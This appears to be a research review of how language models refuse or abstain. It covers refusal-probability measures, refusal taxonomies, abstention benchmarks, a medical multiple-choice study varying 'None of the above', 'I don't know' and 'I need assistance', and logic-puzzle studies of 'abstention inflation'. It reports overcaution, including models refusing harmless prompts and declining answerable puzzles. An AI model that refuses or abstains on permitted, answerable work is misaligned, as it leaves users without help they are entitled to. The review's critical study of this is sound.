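Rather than wait for a model to write a phrase, a researcher can calculate how likely it was to do so. For a prompt $x$ and a phrase $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN TRUTH FROM FALSEHOOD*, added up this probability over a fixed list of refusals, from "Sorry" to "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request". The measure can pick up a tendency before it appears in the replies. While they trained a small model to refuse harmful requests, its refusal probability reached about 10% even for harmless prompts, such as one about how hurricanes form.

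Multiplying token probabilities favours short phrases. Suppose a model gives every token of two phrases a probability of 0.8. A three-token phrase, such as "I don't know", gets $0.8^3 = 0.51$. An eight-token phrase, such as "I need assistance from a doctor on this", gets $0.8^8 = 0.17$. The shorter phrase is three times as likely only because it has fewer tokens.

The figure of 0.17 is correct as a forecast of that exact sentence, but it is misleading as a measure of asking for help in general, because a long phrase has many near-copies ("I need a doctor's help with this") that take some of the probability. Adding up the probabilities of several versions helps, but the result then depends on who wrote the list. Lists can also count the same reply twice. Lu and colleagues include both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", and any reply that opens with the second also opens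 with the first.

The usual correction is to average per token by taking the $T$-th root of the product, $P(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which gives both of the phrases above 0.8. But this can overcorrect, because the end of a stock phrase is easy to predict once the phrase has begun:

| Phrase | Token probabilities | Product | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know | 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
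| I cannot assist with that request | 0.5, 0.1, then 0.95 four times | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The model is more than four times as likely to write "I don't know" as the refusal, but the refusal has a higher per-token average because its last four tokens are predictable enough to offset the improbable "cannot".

A better approach is to compare how likely each phrase is in two different prompts. For example, deleting the right drug from the list might make "I don't know" twice as likely and "I need assistance" five times as likely. The length of the phrases matters much less in this comparison, because a predictable ending stays about equally predictable in both prompts. This measures how much the situation changes each phrase's probability, but not which phrase the model would use more often.

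Not every developer makes the probabilities available, so Wasson and colleagues left out Claude. They ran the other models with reasoning switched off because they couldn't extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned.

### Classifying free text

Free-form replies are closest to what users see. But the researcher has to sort thousands of different sentences into categories, so the results depend on how the researcher labels them.

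The most detailed set of labels for refusals comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They based it on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, and it has three layers:

1. The action: the reply does all, part or none of what the user requested.
2. The reason, if the reply does none of it: no reason (a bare refusal), a lack of capacity, the developer's policy, or ethics.
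3. The manner: the refusal is explicit or implicit, and may come with any of 11 additions, such as an apology, a hedge, criticism of the request or an offer of something else.

Researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, counting some models twice because they were tested with reasoning on and off. In 77% of cases the model replied without complying. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited policy and 1% cited a lack of capacity. Some models strongly favored one kind of refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own.

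GPT-4o produced 144 bare refusals, and 72% of them were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama-3.1-8B produced 141, mostly variations on "I can't fulfill that request." A simple tally counts GPT-4o's roughly 104 identical replies as 104 separate choices of a bare refusal over an explained one. But the model could just as well have learnt the sentence in training and now repeat it whenever it refuses. One test would be to forbid the sentence and see whether the model switches to another bare refusal or starts giving reasons.

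These habits persisted overall when Li and colleagues collected new replies from 13 of the models three months later. On the 138 prompts used in both rounds, the frequency of each feature of manner differed by about 3 percentage points on average. This doesn't show that a given prompt gets the same kind of refusal every time. Habits also change between model versions. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 4% or fewer.

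The labels would need changes to study the three medical phrases. "I don't know" fits under a lack of capacity, but no label covers a request for help. Fine distinctions are also harder to apply. GPT-5.5, which labelled the replies, agreed with human annotators on the reason in 93.5% of test cases, but on whether a reply recommended something morally better in only 80.5%. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 6 of the 20 cases that people had marked as recommending something morally better.

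Large tests of abstention avoid this difficulty by using a single label. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer directly. One example gives a dog's dose of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. A model could reply "How much does she weigh?", "I don't know" or "I can't help with that".

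A second model then reads the reply and must output a single word, "Yes" for an abstention or "No" for anything else. The instructions that Kirichenko and colleagues wrote for this judge count all of the following as abstentions:

- admitting ignorance
- asking for clarification
- declining to assist
- correcting a false assumption
- setting out several perspectives

All three replies about the dog should therefore get a "Yes". A model's score stays the same if one run produces a request for the weight and the next produces "I don't know".

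The choice of judge also affects the measured abstention rate. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which found 83% of the abstentions that people had identified, and 86% of its "Yes" labels were right. For GPT-4o, the figures were 77% and 96%. For every 100 real abstentions in the same set of replies, Llama would therefore label about 97 replies as abstentions and GPT-4o about 80.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each of its 263 tasks has one version that the agent should complete and another with a flaw, such as a missing detail or contradictory instructions. The judge, GPT-5.4, returns "true" or "false" for abstention. An explicit refusal, a request for clarification, a warning and a blocked action all count as "true". The judge also writes a one-sentence reason, which does not affect the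 score.

Liu and colleagues checked 200 of these labels against the majority view of three people and found only four disagreements. The label is accurate for measuring whether agents stop when they should, but an agent that always refuses flawed tasks can get the same abstention score as one that always asks for the missing detail. Sorting the existing replies by form would reveal more about models' habits with little extra work.

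### A design that would test the order

The moral experiment is the best starting point because it covered every pair in both orders and checked each set before averaging. To study ways of declining, the experimenter could use four forms: "None of the listed answers is right", "I don't know", "I need assistance" and "I can't help with that". With only three forms, random choices would too often produce a consistent ranking.

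Four forms make six pairs, four menus of three and one menu of four. Putting each menu in every possible order gives 12, 24 and 24 lists, or 60 in all. The questions should come from kinds of situation fixed in advance, for instance 50 with the right answer deleted, 50 about obscure facts and 50 with a necessary detail missing. Collecting ten replies to each question with each list would require 90,000 replies per model, including 1,000 for each pair in each kind of situation. Replies to the same question are not independent, so adding questions would help more than collecting more replies to each one.

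Each form should have several true synonyms, with one drawn at random for every reply. This requires no extra replies. If a model prefers "I need assistance" to "I don't know" but prefers "I don't know" to "I need help", its preference is for a particular wording rather than for asking for help.

The analysis should first treat each kind of situation and each presentation order separately. The majority preferences should form the same order whichever option comes first. The larger menus test regularity, which requires that adding "I can't help with that" never make "I don't know" more likely to be chosen. Repeating some of the lists with extra spaces would show how much choices vary after trivial changes, and repeating the pairs with "Either would do" as an added option would show which apparent preferences are only indifference.

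Two further checks would test whether the result applies to ordinary use. One is to put the substantive answers back on the list of options and see whether the preference order holds when the model can choose to answer. The other is to ask the same questions without a list and label the form of each reply. If a model picks "I need assistance" from the list when a child's weight is missing, but writes "I don't know" when it replies freely, its preference order applies only to multiple-choice questions.

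## The medical experiment with three wordings

Guo and colleagues tested the three phrases one at a time, then offered two of them together in the same list of options. Their framework, CLEAR (CLinical Evaluation of Ambiguity and Reliability), takes an existing multiple-choice exam and varies the number of wrong options, whether the right one is present, and the wording of the option to abstain.

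### The questions and the options

The questions come from three sources. MedMCQA draws on Indian medical entrance exams and mostly tests recall. MedQA gives short patient histories in the style of the United States licensing exam. JAMA Clinical Challenges (JAMA-CC) are complicated real cases from medical journals, each with four choices and the question "What would you do next?" Guo and colleagues sampled 1,200 questions from each source. Fifteen open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), answered all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answered 400 from each source.

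Every list contains one target option, which is either the correct answer or one of the three phrases, and one to three distractors, which are wrong answers picked at random from the original question. MedQA questions have enough wrong answers for a fourth distractor. With two distractors, the bladder question would appear in four versions. Each would include vancomycin and acyclovir, and the target would be nitrofurantoin, "None of the above" (N), "I don't know" (K) or "I need assistance" (H).

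The correct answer never appears on the same list as an abstention option, and a model that abstained whenever it could would get a perfect score. The experiment can therefore detect too little caution but not too much.

A model that chooses at random from a target and $k$ distractors picks the target with probability $1/(k+1)$, which is 50% with one distractor, 33% with two, 25% with three and 20% with four. Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate its "humility deficit". If a model finds the right drug on 80% of the lists that include it but chooses N on 50% of the lists that don't, its deficit is 30 points.

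Each model answered in two modes. In direct mode it had to reply with a single token, while in reasoning mode it wrote out its clinical reasoning step by step before choosing. The figures below are for direct mode unless noted otherwise.

### Abstention rates

Each cell of the next table gives two averages over the 17 models. The left number is how often they chose the correct answer when it was on the list, and the right number is how often they chose N when N had replaced the correct answer.

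| Distractors | Chance | MedMCQA | MedQA | JAMA-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 74.6% / 57.0% | 76.6% / 64.8% | 71.1% / 55.8% |
| 2 | 33% | 65.4% / 41.6% | 67.5% / 47.7% | 59.3% / 36.8% |
| 3 | 25% | 59.3% / 32.1% | 62.0% / 38.4% | 52.5% / 26.0% |
| 4 | 20% | n/a | 57.4% / 30.0% | n/a |

On average, the models chose N more often than chance, though only just on JAMA-CC with three distractors. They chose H, the request for help, less often than chance on average for every source and every number of distractors, so they weren't guessing. When the only alternative was one wrong answer, they asked for help 36% of the time, 14 points below chance.

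Guo and colleagues infer a "hierarchy of agency" from these rates. Models abstain most readily when the phrase lets them reject the list with authority (N), less readily when it admits uncertainty (K), and least readily when it hands the matter to somebody else (H). This order is based on averages over 17 models, 11 of which have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Each model counts equally in the averages, so one with 1 billion parameters has the same weight as GPT-5.2.

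The individual models differ a great deal. These are the figures for eight of them with three distractors, in the same format as before:

| Model | MedMCQA | MedQA | JAMA-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.7% / 9.7% | 29.4% / 6.3% | 30.5% / 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.1% / 22.7% | 68.8% / 24.3% | 58.7% / 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% / 48.2% | 62.1% / 78.2% | 52.3% / 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8% / 21.6% | 79.1% / 41.3% | 67.2% / 31.7% |
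| Qwen 3 14B | 66.1% / 57.7% | 67.4% / 44.7% | 56.7% / 33.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 68.8% / 38.2% | 77.0% / 36.8% | 61.3% / 21.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% / 40.2% | 88.2% / 59.0% | 69.2% / 29.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.0% / 51.5% | 92.2% / 74.0% | 78.5% / 50.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B is the oddest case because it chose N on MedQA more often than it found the correct answer, which made its humility deficit negative. The 70-billion-parameter version had more medical knowledge and chose N about half as often.

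Guo and colleagues conclude that the deficit grows with model size. This holds for the Gemma 3 family, where the deficit on MedQA rises from 23 points for the smallest model to 45 for the largest, but it is less clear elsewhere. GPT-5.2 had a smaller deficit than the older GPT-4o on all three sources. In their discussion, they also describe GPT-5.2 as having the lowest abstention rate of all the models. Perhaps they mean with another wording, because in the supplement's results for N on JAMA-CC, GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of all 17 models with one, two or three distractors.

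Across the 17 models, accuracy and the N rate rise together, with a correlation of about 0.65 on JAMA-CC with three distractors. The deficit can still grow because accuracy rises faster than the N rate, so a larger deficit does not mean that larger models abstain less.

### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning raised the N rate in most models, sometimes by a lot. With three distractors, Qwen 3 4B went from 24.5% to 50.6% on MedMCQA. The rate fell in other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which dropped from 78.2% to 53.0% on MedQA. The 70B version rose from 41.3% to 54.4%, leaving the two only 1.4 points apart. The 8B model's high abstention rate without reasoning may therefore have been an effect of replying in one token rather than a preference among the options.

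One set of results looks like a technical fault. When Qwen 3 8B reasoned first, its accuracy on MedQA with three distractors fell by 29.8 points, while the 4B and 14B models from the same family gained 9.3 and 2.8 points. It's hard to see why reasoning would hurt only the middle-sized model, so its abstention rates in this mode may be unreliable too.

For H, reasoning did not reliably raise the rate above chance. Guo and colleagues report that reasoning improved abstention under each wording, but the gaps between wordings remained. They also report that where it helped, it often only moved a model from below chance to chance. With one distractor, a model at chance still picks a wrong treatment half the time.

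### Adding "I don't know" to the menu

In a further test, Guo and colleagues added K to a list of three distractors and N. In the prompt, they instructed models to choose N if they could confidently rule out every answer, and K if they were too uncertain to make a diagnosis.

On every source, GPT-4o chose K in fewer than 3% of cases and GPT-5.2 in fewer than 1%. The table compares the averages before and after the addition. The figures for N after the addition are 100% minus the published rates for K and for wrong answers.

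| Source | N before | Wrong before | N after | Wrong after | K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 32% | 68% | 29% | 63% | 8% |
| MedQA | 38% | 62% | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| JAMA-CC | 26% | 74% | 24% | 71% | 5% |

Just including K reduced wrong answers on average, provided both sets of figures come from direct mode, as they appear to. Wrong answers fell by about 3 points on JAMA-CC and about 10 on MedQA. The paper's abstract warns that just including K increases the number of wrong answers, but this is true for only some of the models.

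The models can be sorted by regularity, the condition that adding an option must never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Under this condition, adding K may not raise N's share or the combined share of wrong answers. Guo and colleagues found that only four of the 17 models behaved as expected on JAMA-CC, with K drawing choices away from wrong answers, N or both. In the other 13, either N rose while wrong answers fell, or wrong answers rose while N fell. Taken at face value, both patterns violate regularity. The rise in wrong answers is the dangerous one, and GPT-5.2 is among the models that showed it.

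The count of 13 is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. When a model almost never picks K, the other two shares must add up to nearly 100%, so if one falls by chance, the other rises. Suppose K takes 1% of a model's choices, half from N and half from the wrong answers, so that regularity holds exactly. With 1,200 questions and an N rate of 26%, the N rate would typically differ by about 1.8 points between two independent runs by chance, much more than the half point K takes from it. N or the wrong answers would therefore appear to rise in about 78% of such experiments, or about 13 of 17 models.

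The match is partly luck. Reusing the same questions reduces the noise, and some models chose K more than 1% of the time. If a model chooses K 5% of the time, the figure drops to about 16%. But for a model that almost never uses K, the direction of a small shift means very little. GPT-5.2's wrong answers fell by 2 points on MedQA and rose by 3 on JAMA-CC, and with only 400 questions per source, chance alone could produce either change.

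Some of the shifts are far too large for this explanation. When four small models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 1B and the two smallest versions of Qwen 2.5) reasoned first, they chose K slightly more often once it was available, but their wrong answers on MedMCQA and MedQA rose by 10 to 30 points and they chose N much less often. In direct mode, the same models gave far fewer wrong answers and chose N more often. Adding an option they seldom chose thus moved them towards wrong answers in one mode and towards N in the other, which no fixed set of values for the phrases would produce.

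Two complications remain even for these models. The first is that Guo and colleagues wrote a different system prompt for each task, since the rule about when to use N and when to use K only makes sense with both on the list. Regularity is a condition on changes to the menu, but here the instructions changed too. A model that reads "choose N only if you can confidently rule out every answer" may become more reluctant to choose N and pick a drug instead. That would be a failure to follow instructions, not the attraction effect. Repeating the test with the same instruction in both conditions would settle the matter. Guo and colleagues do say that their main trends held up with different instructions in preliminary tests.

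The other complication is that the menu itself can carry information, since a list that includes "I don't know" suggests that the question may be hard. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which also tested models on altered medical exam questions, found that most models became more uncertain when the list gave them an explicit option to abstain. It measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which finds the set of answers needed to include the right one at a chosen rate, so part of the increase may come from having one more option to include. Still, a model that loses confidence in every drug has a reason to choose N more often, which would explain why N rose in some models, but no reason to choose a wrong drug more often.

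### Whether "None of the above" won because it was true

The tests with a single phrase have a more basic problem. Deleting the right answer makes N the right answer, so models could choose N more often just because they sometimes get the question right.

Suppose a model sees 1,000 questions with the right drug missing. It can tell that every drug is wrong on 300, is unsure on 200, and mistakes a distractor for the right answer on 500. If it uses each phrase only when the phrase is true and otherwise picks the closest drug, its abstention rates will be 30% with N and 20% with K, even though it has no preference between the wordings.

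The differences between the three sources suggest that models may choose N as an answer rather than to express caution. Guo and colleagues expected more abstention on JAMA-CC because its cases are messier and more ambiguous, and they count the low rate there as a failure of caution. That expectation would be right if N expressed caution. If N is an answer, it should become rarer as the questions get harder, because ruling out every option takes knowledge. With three distractors, average accuracy was 62.0% on MedQA, 59.3% on MedMCQA and 52.5% on JAMA-CC, and N rates fell in the same order, from 38.4% to 32.1% to 26.0%. Models with higher accuracy also tended to choose N more often.

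The effect of reasoning fits too. A model that works through the options is more likely to notice that none is right. That is a reason to choose N, but it doesn't make "I need assistance" a better answer.

The rates are also hard to interpret in absolute terms, because some altered questions may still have a defensible answer on the list. Up to 32 of the 100 questions in the study by Bedi and colleagues did. Guo and colleagues generated their lists automatically and acknowledge that they didn't examine how close each distractor is to the truth. If 32% of their MedQA questions had the same flaw, a perfect model would choose N about 68% of the time with every distractor on the list. GPT-5.2 chose it 65% of the time with four distractors. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different samples, but some "wrong" choices may not be errors. The problem is probably worse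 in JAMA-CC, because a patient often has more than one reasonable next step.

However, flawed questions can't explain the difference between wordings, because a defensible second-best drug is equally defensible whether the list ends with N or H.

The objection undermines the top of the inferred order. The experiment gives no good reason to think that models prefer N to K as a way of abstaining, because N was true in every trial. It also does not support the idea that a phrase's authority is what matters, because N is both the most assertive of the three phrases and the only correct answer, and no comparison in the study can separate the two properties.

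Neither K nor H is the correct answer, so truth can't explain a preference between them, but the exam setting might. A typical MedMCQA question asks for a fact, so H is barely a sensible reply. H makes much more sense on JAMA-CC, where many doctors would answer "What would you do next?" with "I need assistance". The models still chose H less often than chance on those cases. This makes their tendency not to ask for help harder to dismiss as an artefact of exams, though they may have interpreted "next" as a request for a treatment or a test.

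The finding that matters most for patients also holds. Models often chose a wrong treatment even when the list included a way out, and no argument about the truth of N can excuse that. In the K condition, a model that could rule out every drug had to choose between a false answer and a slightly inaccurate admission of ignorance, and the admission was obviously safer. When the menu included both phrases, a model could choose N if it could rule out the drugs and K if it couldn't, yet models still picked a distractor on 52% to 71% of the questions.

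It is less certain that the models did so out of an aversion to K. A model that is wrongly convinced by a distractor has no reason to say that it doesn't know. Under the threshold rule for abstaining, overconfidence and a low value for K both make a model choose K less often. Guo and colleagues can't separate the two because they recorded only the options that the models chose, not the probabilities behind them, which they name as a limitation. If models picked distractors at a stated confidence of 40% with K on the list, that would be good evidence of an aversion, whereas 95% would be evidence of bad calibration, meaning that the model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

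The rates depend on the wording, but it is still unclear how much of that is preference. The easiest way to find out would be to put the correct answer back on the list next to the phrase. N would then be false, so a model that kept choosing it over the right drug would be showing a preference for the phrase. If the model chose N only when the drug was missing, it would just be answering the question.

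Guo and colleagues blame preference training, which they think makes models too eager to give the user an answer. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so they could not compare them with the same models before that training.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the study or a replication yet. Guo and colleagues say they will release their code on publication. MedQA and MedMCQA are freely available, so other researchers could rerun two thirds of the experiment with the correct answer restored. The JAMA cases may require a subscription.

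## Other experiments that change the abstention option

When the correct answer is on the list, models seldom abstain on medical questions, but they often do on logic puzzles. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models questions that listed both the correct answer and an "Unknown" option. On 500 questions from MedQA, no model chose "Unknown" more than 2.5% of the time. On true/false puzzles, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

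Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation". Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite failure. Training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at abstaining on questions they shouldn't answer directly.

### Adding "Unknown" to true/false questions

The puzzles came from two collections, FLD and FOLIO, with 500 from each, half of them true and half false. The FLD puzzles are machine-generated and take up to 20 steps of deduction from nonsense facts such as "If some person is an adventure it entrenches meningoencephalitis." People wrote the FOLIO puzzles in ordinary English, with shorter chains of reasoning. The last column of the table can be derived from the two before it.

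| Puzzles and model | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with it | Abstention rate | Accuracy on questions still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| FLD, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
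| FOLIO, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

These models may not behave like the public versions with the same names, because a partner company hosted them on its own computers. Ling and colleagues note that this made their performance very different. The difference matters less for comparisons within one model.

On four multiple-choice exams, including MedQA, the extra option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points overall, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of the questions in any exam. The letter labels weren't the reason for the low abstention, since abstention rates changed by at most 6.3 points when Ling and colleagues relabelled the true/false answers as A, B and C.

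But the instructions also differed between the two kinds of question. In the multiple-choice exams, the researchers only added "E. Unknown" to the list. In the FLD puzzles, they also changed the instruction from deciding whether a statement is "true or false" to deciding whether it is "true, false, or undetermined". They changed FOLIO's instruction in the same way, using the word "uncertain". Both collections also contain puzzles for which "Unknown" is the correct answer, because the facts don't settle the matter. On 600 of those, the models chose it 85.1% of the time. So the instruction may have prompted some of the abstentions, and a third answer is more natural for these puzzles than for an exam question about drugs.

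Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know", and none of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference. They then tried two irrelevant words, "Triangular" and "Cerulean". Models chose these nearly as often as "Unknown", with an average difference of 2.5 points and a maximum of 6.2. One model's output read, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." The change of instruction matters most for the result with irrelevant words.

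Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option is called. But the instruction still included the word "undetermined" when the list read "True, False, Cerulean", so a model could work out by elimination that "Cerulean" meant "undetermined". Likewise, "I don't know" in this prompt probably meant that the facts don't settle the question. Running the "Cerulean" test with the original instruction, "true or false", would show how much abstention the extra option causes by itself.

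### Whether the models knew the answers

Ling and colleagues argue that much of this abstention doesn't express real uncertainty, since the models could have answered many of the puzzles. But their accuracy figures partly support the opposite view, because the models mostly abstained where they had been close to guessing. On balance, out of every 100 puzzles, the new option turned about 20 correct answers and 15 wrong ones into abstentions. The models had therefore been right on roughly 57% of the puzzles they gave up, where chance is 50%, and on about 91% of those they kept answering.

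Whether adding "Unknown" improves the models' scores depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns nothing, adding "Unknown" lowers their scores by about 5 points per 100 puzzles. If a wrong answer loses 1.5 points, adding it raises their scores by about 2.

For a more direct test, the researchers returned to the puzzles on which models had abstained and made them choose between true and false. The models got 66.1% right. Some of those would be lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share $\alpha$ of the puzzles and guesses the rest, the proportion it gets right is

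$$P = \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha = 2P - 1$$

With $P = 0.661$, the models knew about 32% of the answers. Ling and colleagues call this a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions that weren't genuine. That seems too strong, because the rerun gave the models a second attempt and a valuable hint that an answer existed. It was a follow-up message that told the model to pay more attention and said the question "can be reasoned out". Applying the same formula to the 57% from the first attempt gives only about 15%. GPT-5.4-nano, which abstained on 69.4% of the FLD puzzles, got 52.5% of those right in the rerun, no better than guessing.

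The researchers also asked the models whether they had abstained because the puzzle was too difficult and they gave up, or because it was objectively unanswerable. The models chose "objectively unanswerable" 94.6% to 100% of the time, although every puzzle was answerable. Ling and colleagues interpret this as a failure of self-knowledge. But the models had just given an answer that meant "undetermined given the facts", and "objectively unanswerable" repeats that answer. A model would also choose it if it looked for a proof, missed it and concluded that none existed. That would be a logical error rather than an excessive preference for abstaining.

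One of the published examples looks like that kind of mistake. The statement is "Jack is a thing and an iPhone", and the correct answer is "False". GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing in the premises forces Jack to be an iPhone, then answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues say that this reasoning reached the correct answer and that only the final word was wrong. But failing to prove a statement doesn't make it false. Under the premises, Jack is either a human or a phone, and they imply that he is human, so he can't be a phone of any kind. The model never took that last step, so "Uncertain" was the right conclusion from the reasoning it wrote.

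For every abstention, a second language model read the written reasoning and judged which answer it supported. It judged that the reasoning supported the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%. Ling and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that these results can't be distinguished from an even split, so the written reasoning doesn't show that the models knew the answers.

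The abstentions were at least stable. When the researchers asked the same puzzles three more times, the models abstained every time on 66.1% of them, compared with about 8% expected if all puzzles had been equally likely to produce an abstention. Whether a model abstains therefore depends on the particular puzzle, as one would also expect if the model found some puzzles harder than others.

### The layers of the network and the effect of training

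A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces scores for the next token. The logit lens technique converts an earlier layer's output into scores too, which roughly indicates the word the model would produce if it stopped there. Ling and colleagues applied it to Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, and tracked how strongly each of 33 layers favored "UNKNOWN" over "PROVED" and "DISPROVED".

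Adding "UNKNOWN" to the permitted answers made a difference mainly in the last eight layers. The size of the difference depended on the version of the model:

| Version of Olmo-3-7B | Average rise in the log-odds of "UNKNOWN" | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 4.7 | 110 |
| Pretraining, then instruction tuning | 13.9 | 1,000,000 |
| Pretraining, then reinforcement learning | 0.63 | 1.9 |

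Ling and colleagues interpret this as a late override, in which the last layers replace a correct answer with "Unknown", but the probe doesn't establish that. The comparison prompt didn't permit "UNKNOWN" as an answer, so a model that follows instructions well should have given it almost no probability there and much more once the prompt allowed it. This may explain most of the large rise in the instruction-tuned version. The probe also didn't look for the correct answer in the middle layers, a check that the appendix names as the natural next step.

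A second comparison fits ordinary uncertainty rather well. In the last layer of the instruction-tuned version, scores for "UNKNOWN" differed by only 1.0 between puzzles on which the model abstained and puzzles that it got wrong without the option to abstain.

The Gemma 4 family provides better evidence that training matters. The researchers tested four sizes with and without instruction tuning. In the two smaller sizes, tuning raised both accuracy and abstention. On FLD, each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 extra points of abstention. In the two larger sizes, tuning still raised accuracy, but the difference in abstention between tuned and untuned models mostly disappeared. Abstention fell with size in the tuned models and rose with size in the untuned ones. This is only one family, so the pattern may not hold in others.

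Models also abstained more on harder puzzles, with a correlation of 0.32 between the number of steps and abstention, though the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on puzzles with one to three steps. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the rate by at most 7.4 points. Moving "Unknown" to the first or second place changed it by at most 4.1 points, so position bias explains very little of the abstention.

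### "I don't know" as a signal to stop

"None of the above" and "I don't know" can also signal to a program that a model has finished choosing. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied questions with several correct answers, such as tagging a biomedical paper with every subject that applies. Models tended to select too few answers, so the researchers had a program take the model's most probable option, remove it from the list and ask again. After the first selection, the program added "None of the above" to the list. It stopped when the model chose that phrase or when the probability of the latest selection passed 90%.

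They then replaced "None of the above" (N) with "I don't know" (K) in tests of three small models. Precision is the share of selected options that are correct, and recall is the share of correct options that the model selects. A pass is one run of the model.

| Model and stopping phrase | Exactly the right set | Precision | Recall | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-7B, N | 29.3% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 6,339 |
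| Phi3-7B, K | 28.2% | 80.9% | 73.3% | 6,667 |
| Llama3-8B, N | 19.9% | 78.7% | 56.2% | 4,975 |
| Llama3-8B, K | 17.6% | 75.5% | 58.0% | 5,066 |
| Bloomz-7B, N | 20.2% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 5,440 |
| Bloomz-7B, K | 18.0% | 65.6% | 55.8% | 5,528 |

When the option was "I don't know", all three models kept selecting answers for longer. They found more of the correct answers but also added more wrong ones, and they got the whole set right slightly less often. Xu and colleagues suggest that models prefer picking a wrong answer to saying "I don't know", possibly because preference training rewards answers that people like.

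That explanation treats stopping as a form of declining, but by this stage the model has already given at least one answer. Suppose the biomedical paper is about mice and diabetes, and the model has selected both subjects. "None of the above" is now true of the remaining subjects. "I don't know" is an odd way to stop, because the model may have correctly ruled those subjects out. It can only signal that it has finished by using a phrase that means something else, so avoiding that phrase could be a sign that the model interprets it correctly.

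The difference is also small. Across roughly 1,650 questions, "I don't know" led to about one extra pass for every five questions in Phi3-7B and one for every 18 or 19 in the other two models. The 90% rule probably makes the effect look smaller, because it often ends the selection before the model reaches either phrase. When Xu and colleagues removed that rule and relied on "None of the above" alone, Phi3-7B needed 9,380 passes instead of 6,339. They didn't report the same test with "I don't know".

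### Abstaining when unsure and abstaining when nothing is correct

The clearest effect of wording comes from an experiment that kept the abstaining reply the same and changed the condition for using it. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took mathematics questions with ten options, deleted the correct one and let models either choose from the other nine or reply "ABSTAIN". They announced a score of 4 points for a correct answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Then they gave one of three instructions:

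- Choose whatever maximizes the expected score.
- "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN."
- "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN."

Two precautions make these results easier to interpret than those of the medical experiment. Kim and Jung removed 119 of the 1,237 questions because the official answer looked wrong or another option was defensible. For example, one question's official answer was the ratio 1:04, but the options also included 15:60, which is the same ratio. They also looked separately at the questions that each model had answered correctly all three times when the correct option was available. On those questions, a wrong choice is unlikely to come from not knowing the mathematics. The table gives the percentage of them on which the model chose a wrong option after the correct one was removed.

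| Model | Maximize the score | If unsure | If none is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4 | 20.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 21.7 | 22.8 | 13.6 |

Telling models to abstain when no choice is correct reduced wrong choices in all six models. Telling them to abstain when unsure helped three models, but the other three did slightly or considerably worse than with the scoring rule alone.

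This makes sense if the models take the instructions literally. A model that has worked out the answer but can't find it on the list isn't unsure about the mathematics. It may be unsure what the examiner wants, but the second instruction doesn't mention that possibility. The third does, which also gives the model information about the test.

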